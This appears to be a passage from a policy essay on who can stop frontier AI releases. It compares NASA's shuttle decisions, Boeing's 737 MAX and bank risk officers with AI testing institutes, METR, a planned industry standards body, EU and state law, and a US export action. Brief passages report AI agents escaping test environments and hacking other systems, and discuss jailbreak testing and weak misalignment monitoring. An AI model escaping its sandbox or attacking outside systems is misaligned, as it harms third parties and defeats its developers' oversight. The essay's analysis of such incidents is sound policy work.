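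Meta's spending supports part of this argument. In 2025 it spent about $21 billion on Reality Labs, its division for virtual reality headsets and similar products. A chief executive without voting control would have found it much harder to keep spending that much while investors complained. If Zuckerberg thought a model was dangerous, he could delay it for six months and lose sales, and impatient shareholders could not remove him.

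That is an advantage over a company whose investors could replace a cautious chief executive. But the same votes protect Zuckerberg if he launches a model that his safety staff want to hold back. Founder control therefore makes the decision depend more on one person's judgement. The founder's long-term plans may also call for speed. Meta lists "Move Fast" among its core values, saying "we don't wait until next week to do something we could do today".

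Voting control also does not remove competitive pressure. A founder who has it can ignore shareholders who want faster growth, but he may want to beat rivals more than any shareholder does.

The research on company value cannot show whether founders make safer release decisions. In these studies, a careless launch that harmed strangers but raised profits would look like a success, and a delay that prevented an attack like lost revenue. The evidence for expiry dates therefore concerns protecting investors, who may not want more caution than the founder does.

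Meta's other shareholders have shown much more interest in equal voting rights than in safety. In May 2026 a proposal on child safety and executives' pay received 3.4% of the vote, and one on data protection and AI chatbots received 6.6%. If Zuckerberg voted against both, roughly a tenth of the other votes supported the first and about a fifth the second. Some investors who opposed them may have disliked the wording or trusted the company's existing policies. But if Zuckerberg lost his extra votes, the shareholders who gained power over Meta's board would not obviously use it to slow a release.

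## Safety authority in spaceflight, aviation and banking

Safety objections can fail even in an organization with no controlling founder. NASA had no shareholders and formally reviewed every space shuttle before flight, but it launched Challenger on 28 January 1986 after engineers had spent the previous evening arguing against the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators then questioned the people who could have stopped the launch, so the public knows far more about that decision than about any release of an AI model.

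### The night before Challenger's launch

A shuttle flight required four levels of approval. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates. The shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, then had to approve the flight, followed by Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. One contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the solid rocket boosters, which had rubber O-rings sealing the joints between their segments. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

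According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard on the afternoon of 27 January that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C). Cold stiffens rubber, and they feared the O-rings would seal too slowly. At 5:45 pm they raised this in a call with the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood them to be asking for a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions and decided not to alert him.

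A larger group held a second call at 8:45 pm. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joe Kilminster, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

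Hardy's answer gave Thiokol something close to a veto, which it had just used. But Mulloy kept challenging the engineers' reasoning. He objected that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

They talked for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, used sketches and photographs to argue their case until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said the company had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers. At about 11 pm, Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed,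 and nobody spoke.

Lund testified that he changed his mind because NASA normally made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not do that, because Boisjoly had no figures to show how much the cold increased the danger, and hot gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of Challenger's seals had not failed. A proof that they would all fail would therefore have been wrong.

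Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay after the call and was told it was not his concern. Around midnight Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships. They did not mention the O-rings, because Mulloy considered the issue one for his own level, where it had been resolved. Marshall's director, William Lucas, had heard before the second call that Thiokol had a concern. At 5 am Mulloy told him it had been resolved in favour of launching. Lucas was outside the chain of launch decisions and did not pass this on. The mission managers met at 9 am and discussed ice on the launch pad.

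Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. He said this in hindsight, but if any of them had been told, the engineers' opposition would at least have reached someone who had not spent the evening arguing with them.

In July 1985, after hot gas badly eroded a seal on one flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal reason not to fly. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior managers, Aldrich and Moore, did not know it existed. Mulloy could both apply the constraint and waive it. OpenAI's chief executive similarly approves both launches and changes to the safety framework, though the board can reverse his decisions.

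NASA's safety staff played no part in the decision. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call with Thiokol, and the team that managed the countdown didn't include one. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth. The safety staff might have noticed the pattern in the O-ring data. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had a problem with these seals, but more than half of the next 16 did.

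### Columbia and the independent technical authority

The Presidential Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office under an associate administrator who reported to the head of the agency. But it did not give the associate administrator direct authority over safety staff at the centres, and the programmes they checked continued to fund much of their work.

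On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch and damaged its heat protection. While Columbia was still in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) contrasts this with a sound safety culture, in which managers must show that an operation is safe. NASA had put the same burden of proof on Thiokol's engineers 17 years earlier.

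NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found that safety staff were largely silent. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so it paid the people who were supposed to question its decisions. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme manager on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work.

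Waivers had become routine too. Of the 4,222 shuttle components in the most critical categories, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

In 2002 a task force proposed that three parties hold "keys" to a launch: NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body. Any of them could stop a flight by withholding its key. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down preparations for a flight. It recommended a technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board's *Recommendations* required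 NASA to have a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again.

NASA first gave the authority to individual experts called warrant holders. They did not report to programme managers, and their funding came from a pool at headquarters. A warrant holder had as much authority as the programme manager on questions of human safety, and headquarters could settle disagreements between them. The task group that assessed NASA's preparations judged in a status report published by SpaceRef that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

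The arrangement did not last long, and by 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, was moving technical authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. He kept the central division of powers. Engineers outside a programme manager's chain of command set the safety requirements, so the manager could not change them. The manager certified that a flight met the requirements, and the safety office certified that he had complied. Engineers in the departments knew the hardware better than a distant expert would, but they worked alongside the projects they had to judge.

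NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes this process as carrying out the board's recommendation, but it seems to be a weaker version of what the board recommended. In NASA's current description, technical authorities approve waivers of the requirements they are responsible for, while the programme manager "remains responsible for the safe conduct" of the work.

The shuttle flew 22 more times without another fatal accident before it retired in 2011, but that is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about 67%.

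NASA still seems to have trouble with such decisions. In June 2024 it launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule, although engineers had found a helium leak days before. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*, NASA and Boeing spent weeks deciding whether the crew could return in Starliner, then brought it back empty. The astronauts came home safely on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

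NASA held back a dangerous Starliner flight, at considerable expense and embarrassment. But in February 2026 its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was "decision making and leadership" rather than hardware, The Space Review reported. A week later NASA replaced its head of space operations and the manager of the programme that had overseen Starliner, but did not publicly link the changes to the flight.

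### Boeing, its directors and its regulator

Unlike NASA, Boeing needs a government certificate before airlines can fly a new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

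The FAA had never had enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it delegated much of the work to Boeing. Boeing chose employees to examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf and decide whether they met the regulations. Boeing paid these employees, and they reported to Boeing managers. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed such people individually, and they had dealt directly with its engineers. The FAA could still keep any item for its own review, but it had to know which items mattered.

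Boeing made the MCAS software considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn about the aircraft were unaware of the change. Boeing's employees in the delegated unit also reported pressure. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, according to the final report on the 737 MAX by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

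The FAA had a second chance to act after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, by which time most other countries had done so.

Boeing's directors had no committee devoted to aircraft safety before the crashes. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but focused on financial risk. Shareholders sued under the oversight duty, as a Blue Bell investor had over listeria in the company's ice cream. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case against the directors proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

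The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) gives two grounds for her ruling. The shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, and that it ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. Zurn had to assume that the allegations were true, so she did not find the directors liable, but they still faced a trial. Boeing's officers were closer to the aircraft, but she dismissed the claims against them, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

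The directors settled that November for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety or a related field and appoint an ombudsman for the employees who did certification work for the FAA. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised other boards to supervise critical safety risks and document that they had done so. That is sound legal advice, but a board could follow it by keeping better minutes without making anything safer.

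Boeing had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee of its board in 2019, along with a new safety organisation whose head reported to both the committee and the chief engineer. Boeing's engineers would also report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of individual aircraft programmes. Investigators had recommended much the same remedies to NASA.

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Nobody died. Four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it for a repair without recording that they had done so, and nobody knew to inspect it afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision, and criticised the FAA's oversight.

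Nobody knows how many problems the committee had prevented, so the accident does not prove that it was useless. The accident also arose in manufacturing, not in design as the MCAS problem had. But a committee of directors depends on records, and in this case there was no record. The FAA could do more. It grounded similar aircraft within a day and then barred Boeing from increasing MAX production, which gave Boeing a strong financial reason to fix its factories.

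### Risk officers at banks

One accident can show how a decision went wrong, but not whether a different structure would usually do better. Banking provides more cases to compare. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the US Federal Reserve to require risk committees on the boards of large banking companies. Under rules the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014, an independent director must chair the committee, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The largest banking companies must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive. The rules do not require banks to give the committee or the risk officer a veto over individual loans or investments.

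In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether banks with strong risk functions were safer. They scored more than 70 of the largest American bank holding companies for each year from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, and if its risk committee met often and had experienced members. Pay is a clever measure because it suggests how seriously other executives take the officer's objections.

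Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared American banks' share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as the independence of the board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. Boards that served shareholders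 well may have encouraged their banks to take risks that were profitable until 2007.

These are correlations, and they may arise because cautious banks both hire powerful risk officers and make safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same banks over time, which helps to rule out lasting differences between banks. Their method cannot rule out changes within a bank, such as a new chief executive who strengthens the risk office and cuts risky lending in the same year. A bank that expects trouble might also give its risk officer more power, though that would tend to make strong risk officers look less effective than they are. Like the research on founder control, both studies leave out most of the harm to outsiders.

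Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023 even though it met most of the formal requirements. Its chief risk officer had stepped down in April 2022, and the bank had no successor in place until around the end of the year. The bank had put deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion the day before the collapse.

The bank had bought most of those bonds before the risk officer left, so the vacancy does not explain most of the purchases. But it left the bank in 2022 without a senior executive whose job was to press for protection while rates were rising. The board's risk committee did meet more often that year, 18 times compared with seven in 2021.

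The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published by vice chair Michael Barr in April 2023, found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk. In 2022 its managers changed the assumptions in their model, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds. Supervisors had identified many weaknesses but were slow to make the bank fix them, and 31 supervisory findings were still open when it failed.

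### What carries over to AI releases

Evidence from both NASA and the banks suggests that safety staff need protection from the managers they check. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, and members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on the chief executive for their one-year appointments. A company could have a board committee set the safety budget and give that committee sole power to dismiss the head of safety, as Facebook's 2019 settlement did for its privacy officers. The bank studies make this look promising but do not show that it would work at an AI company, where engineers might stop sharing information with a head of safety who reports to the board.

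The lesson about the burden of proof applies most directly to AI. An AI company's safety staff will rarely be able to prove that a model will cause a disaster, just as Boisjoly could not prove that the seals would fail. If managers may launch unless somebody proves danger, they will nearly always launch. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework put the burden on those who want to launch by requiring an approved safety case before general release. A company has to keep the burden there in the last few days before a launch, which is when Thiokol's managers shifted it.

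Dissent also has to reach the person who decides, in the dissenters' own words. On the morning of the launch, Mulloy described the engineers' objection to Lucas as a concern that others had resolved. Anthropic's policy of sending employees' comments to the board and the trustees along with a Risk Report guards against this, though the comments are usually sent only after managers have approved the report. A company could require the safety staff to sign a launch recommendation or state in writing why they will not.

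An AI company can change the measure at least as easily as Silicon Valley Bank could. Managers can choose a different test, or decide that a result just over a threshold reflects a flaw in the test. Sometimes they will be right. The Columbia board recommended giving the authority to grant waivers to people with no responsibility for the schedule, and an AI company could do the same for exceptions to its safety framework.

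Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The FAA's staff could estimate 15 crashes because aviation has decades of records on how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a new model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, and each model differs from the last. A record of safe releases offers little reassurance either. Mulloy could point to 24 successful flights, but at the shuttle's eventual rate of loss, a run that long was more likely than not.

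Aircraft and shuttles also change slowly. Boeing took more than five years to develop the MAX, and NASA spent over two years preparing to fly again after Columbia. An AI company may release several major models in one year, so an authority that took months to examine each one would soon be examining models the company had already replaced. To keep up, the authority would have to examine models during training, with continuous access to test results.

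NASA could do nothing to save Challenger once the boosters had lit, but an AI company can withdraw a model that it hosts. A model's release is as final as a launch only if the company publishes the weights, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

The largest difference is that aviation and banking have regulators with the power to intervene. The FAA failed to ground the MAX before the second crash, but it then grounded every one in the country for 20 months. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's books at any time and order changes. Boeing's safety committee and the banks' risk officers work under these regulators, so their record may overstate what similar bodies could achieve at an AI company without one. The MAX also shows that a regulator can come to rely on a company's own employees when they know the technology best, and governments that want to judge AI models face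 a similar shortage of experts.

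## Outside evaluators, industry bodies and governments

Few outside bodies that examine AI models have powers like those of aviation and banking regulators. Most can only tell the company, and sometimes the public, what they found.

### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested frontier models before release since 2024. Companies voluntarily give them early access. The testers measure, for instance, how much a model could help with a cyberattack. They also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around the model's safeguards. They report their findings to the company, which decides what to do.

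A small team with a few weeks to test a model can't try everything that users will try once it is public. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK institute and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking it and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic (Quartz, 2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any dangerous request. Days after the launch, a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, alarmed the US government enough that it acted against both models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The new jailbreak may have been narrower than the kind the testers were looking for.

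Results can also reach the public late. The UK institute published its worrying findings about GPT-6 Astra 25 days after OpenAI released the model. Even if OpenAI had seen them before the launch, nothing would have required it to wait.

### METR and the embedded evaluators

On 20 October 2026 the nonprofit METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but more because the models had limited capabilities than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

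That is only partly reassuring, because the main reason for thinking the risk is low gets weaker with each more capable model. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review appeared three months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic published a technical report on a newer model within the next three weeks. METR could not have delayed that model. METR's criticism matters only if Anthropic's managers, trustees, customers or regulators act on it.

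Evaluators embedded in a company could raise objections much earlier, because they can follow a model through training and internal use. They can also ask to see what managers left out of a report. Dario Amodei proposed in the autumn that AI companies admit outside evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with some, and OpenAI named four such organisations in November.

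No company appears to have given outside evaluators a veto. They also work at the company's invitation, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. This problem was worse for Boeing's certification staff, who were employed by the company whose planes they assessed. A contract could help by letting evaluators publish an objection without the company's permission and barring the company from ending the arrangement because of it.

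### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the idea to 14 July 2026, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run regulator of US stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December.

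The companies had wanted the government to take part. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that the White House drafted an order for a public-private body. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

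SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices. Its founders have not decided whether it should test models itself. CAISI already tests models, but some members of the working group think it has too few resources for the job.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) have not set out its enforcement powers. US law gives the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) its powers. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, it can expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA works only because of the SEC, and that SAFA has no equivalent.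 If Google released a model despite SAFA's objection, SAFA could criticise or perhaps expel Google, but Google could keep selling the model.

SAFA also isn't expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first, so it might have no say over the releases that are hardest to reverse. According to 李, some people in the industry fear instead that the three companies will write standards that keep smaller open-source competitors out.

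Members could give SAFA a real veto by agreeing not to release a model until a certified auditor had cleared it. But competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, may reduce that risk because it approves regular meetings between the companies to set safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories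 over harm to consumers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has already let outsiders overrule it on posts, though not on AI models. In 2020 its Oversight Board, a panel that includes lawyers, academics and journalists, began hearing users' appeals over what Facebook and Instagram remove or leave up. Meta agreed in the board's charter to carry out each ruling on a post unless that would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must answer publicly but can refuse.

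Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a separate trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It can't take that money back over a ruling it dislikes, although it can decline to add more. It also can't amend the charter unless the trustees and the board agree. These limits make the board harder for Zuckerberg to get rid of than a committee of directors.

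Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove a post, but it can only recommend that Meta suspend an account. In 2023 it ruled on a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend him. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. These changes affected far more posts than all of the board's rulings combined, but the board had no power to stop them.

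The board has also had trouble getting information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment.

An AI company could adapt the Oversight Board's arrangement to model releases, with a trust that pays a panel of technical experts and a charter that forbids the company to release certain models without the panel's consent. The charter would have to define those models by measured capability, or managers could decide that a model fell outside the panel's scope. The panel would also need to work much faster than the Oversight Board, which hears a few dozen cases a year and takes weeks or months to decide each case, nearly always after the post has appeared.

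Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, but delaying a model could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta's record of obeying its Oversight Board on posts is therefore weak evidence that a company would obey a similar panel on a major launch. It is also unclear who could sue a company that broke its promise to obey. A provision in the company's charter would be safer than a promise.

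### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority the power to remove a model from the market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

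The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $60 billion, the maximum fine is $1.8 billion.

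The Commission can veto a release, but a developer doesn't need its permission to launch. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, send the Commission a safety report on a new model by about the time they release it. Any intervention is therefore likely to come after launch, which is too late for an open-weight model.

The first big test of these powers may concern incidents during testing rather than a release. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such incidents, because the Act exempts developers' research and testing before a model goes on the market.

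That defence looks stronger for the unreleased prototype involved in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and came from a series that OpenAI had begun to release in late June. If the Commission accepted the exemption for the prototype, it would have little say over a company's most capable models until the company chose to sell them.

### California and New York

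California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

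SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. A company could disclose a serious danger, follow its own framework, launch anyway and still comply fully with the law. The penalties are also small compared with the revenue from a major model, although paying them would embarrass a company. The two states' agreements with OpenAI leave the power to stop a release with OpenAI's own committee.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further, banning developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban and largely follows California's approach. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both states define a frontier model by the computing power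 used to train it, so a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power could avoid the rules.

### How the US government withdrew Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency (NSA) use a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models the review covers. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it even to trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so officials who had concerns after reviewing a model would have no power under it to stop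 the release.

Ten days later, having failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back its new models, the government restricted access to them. On the evening of 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, he relied on a 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

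The letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specific national security reason. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

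The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. By then OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners whose names it shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this at the government's request and objected to the process becoming "the long-term default". The government cleared the wider launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch.

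The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. This fits how OpenAI behaved, but the government's legal position is weaker than the phrase "licensing system" suggests. Another Just Security article, about the June order, argues that courts would quickly block a permit requirement with no basis in statute. American users lost Fable 5 under the export law only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company that could verify nationality might have kept its American customers.

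Agencies finished the details of the voluntary review in August, but the White House had still not published them by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models the review covered. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the review does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

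The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, because these centres have security-cleared staff and no financial stake in the result.

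### Proposals for a federal law

Congress has not given any agency clear power over releases. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, and another bill that would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress did only that, it could remove California's disclosure rules without replacing them.

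The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model. The president would have to disclose the decision, courts could review it, and Congress might also be able to overturn it. The Center sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began to develop a model or wanted to deploy one internally. A federal agency or a licensed private auditor would check its work. The government would block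 the development of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a similar position within hours. They wrote that progress past successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

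Anthropic's earlier lobbying is a reason to wait for the details. A draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. His November principles are closer to what such critics want, but they don't settle how much evidence the government would need before it could act.

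### Arguments over outside approval

Supporters of outside approval point out that a public agency earns nothing from a launch. Directors, and even trustees with no financial stake, want their company to survive, which a long delay can threaten. An agency's officials don't have that worry, and they answer, at least indirectly, to the people who would be harmed. Voters seem to like outside standards too. In a poll Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

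An agency can also apply one rule to every company. Anthropic pointed to less careful competitors when it weakened its safety policy in February 2026. A law that also bound OpenAI, Google and Meta would remove much of that excuse, though Chinese developers could still publish open models that Americans can download. But a rule for American companies would cover most frontier models, and the government could restrict the use of foreign ones separately.

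Critics doubt that officials know enough to decide whether to approve a model. A drug regulator can test a compound with a known formula, but nobody fully understands how a large model produces its answers. CAISI is short of resources, and government testers missed the problem that later alarmed the government. But an agency could require the developer to present evidence of safety, and refuse approval if the evidence was poor, without understanding the model better than the developer does. It can also use classified knowledge of how attackers work, which companies often lack.

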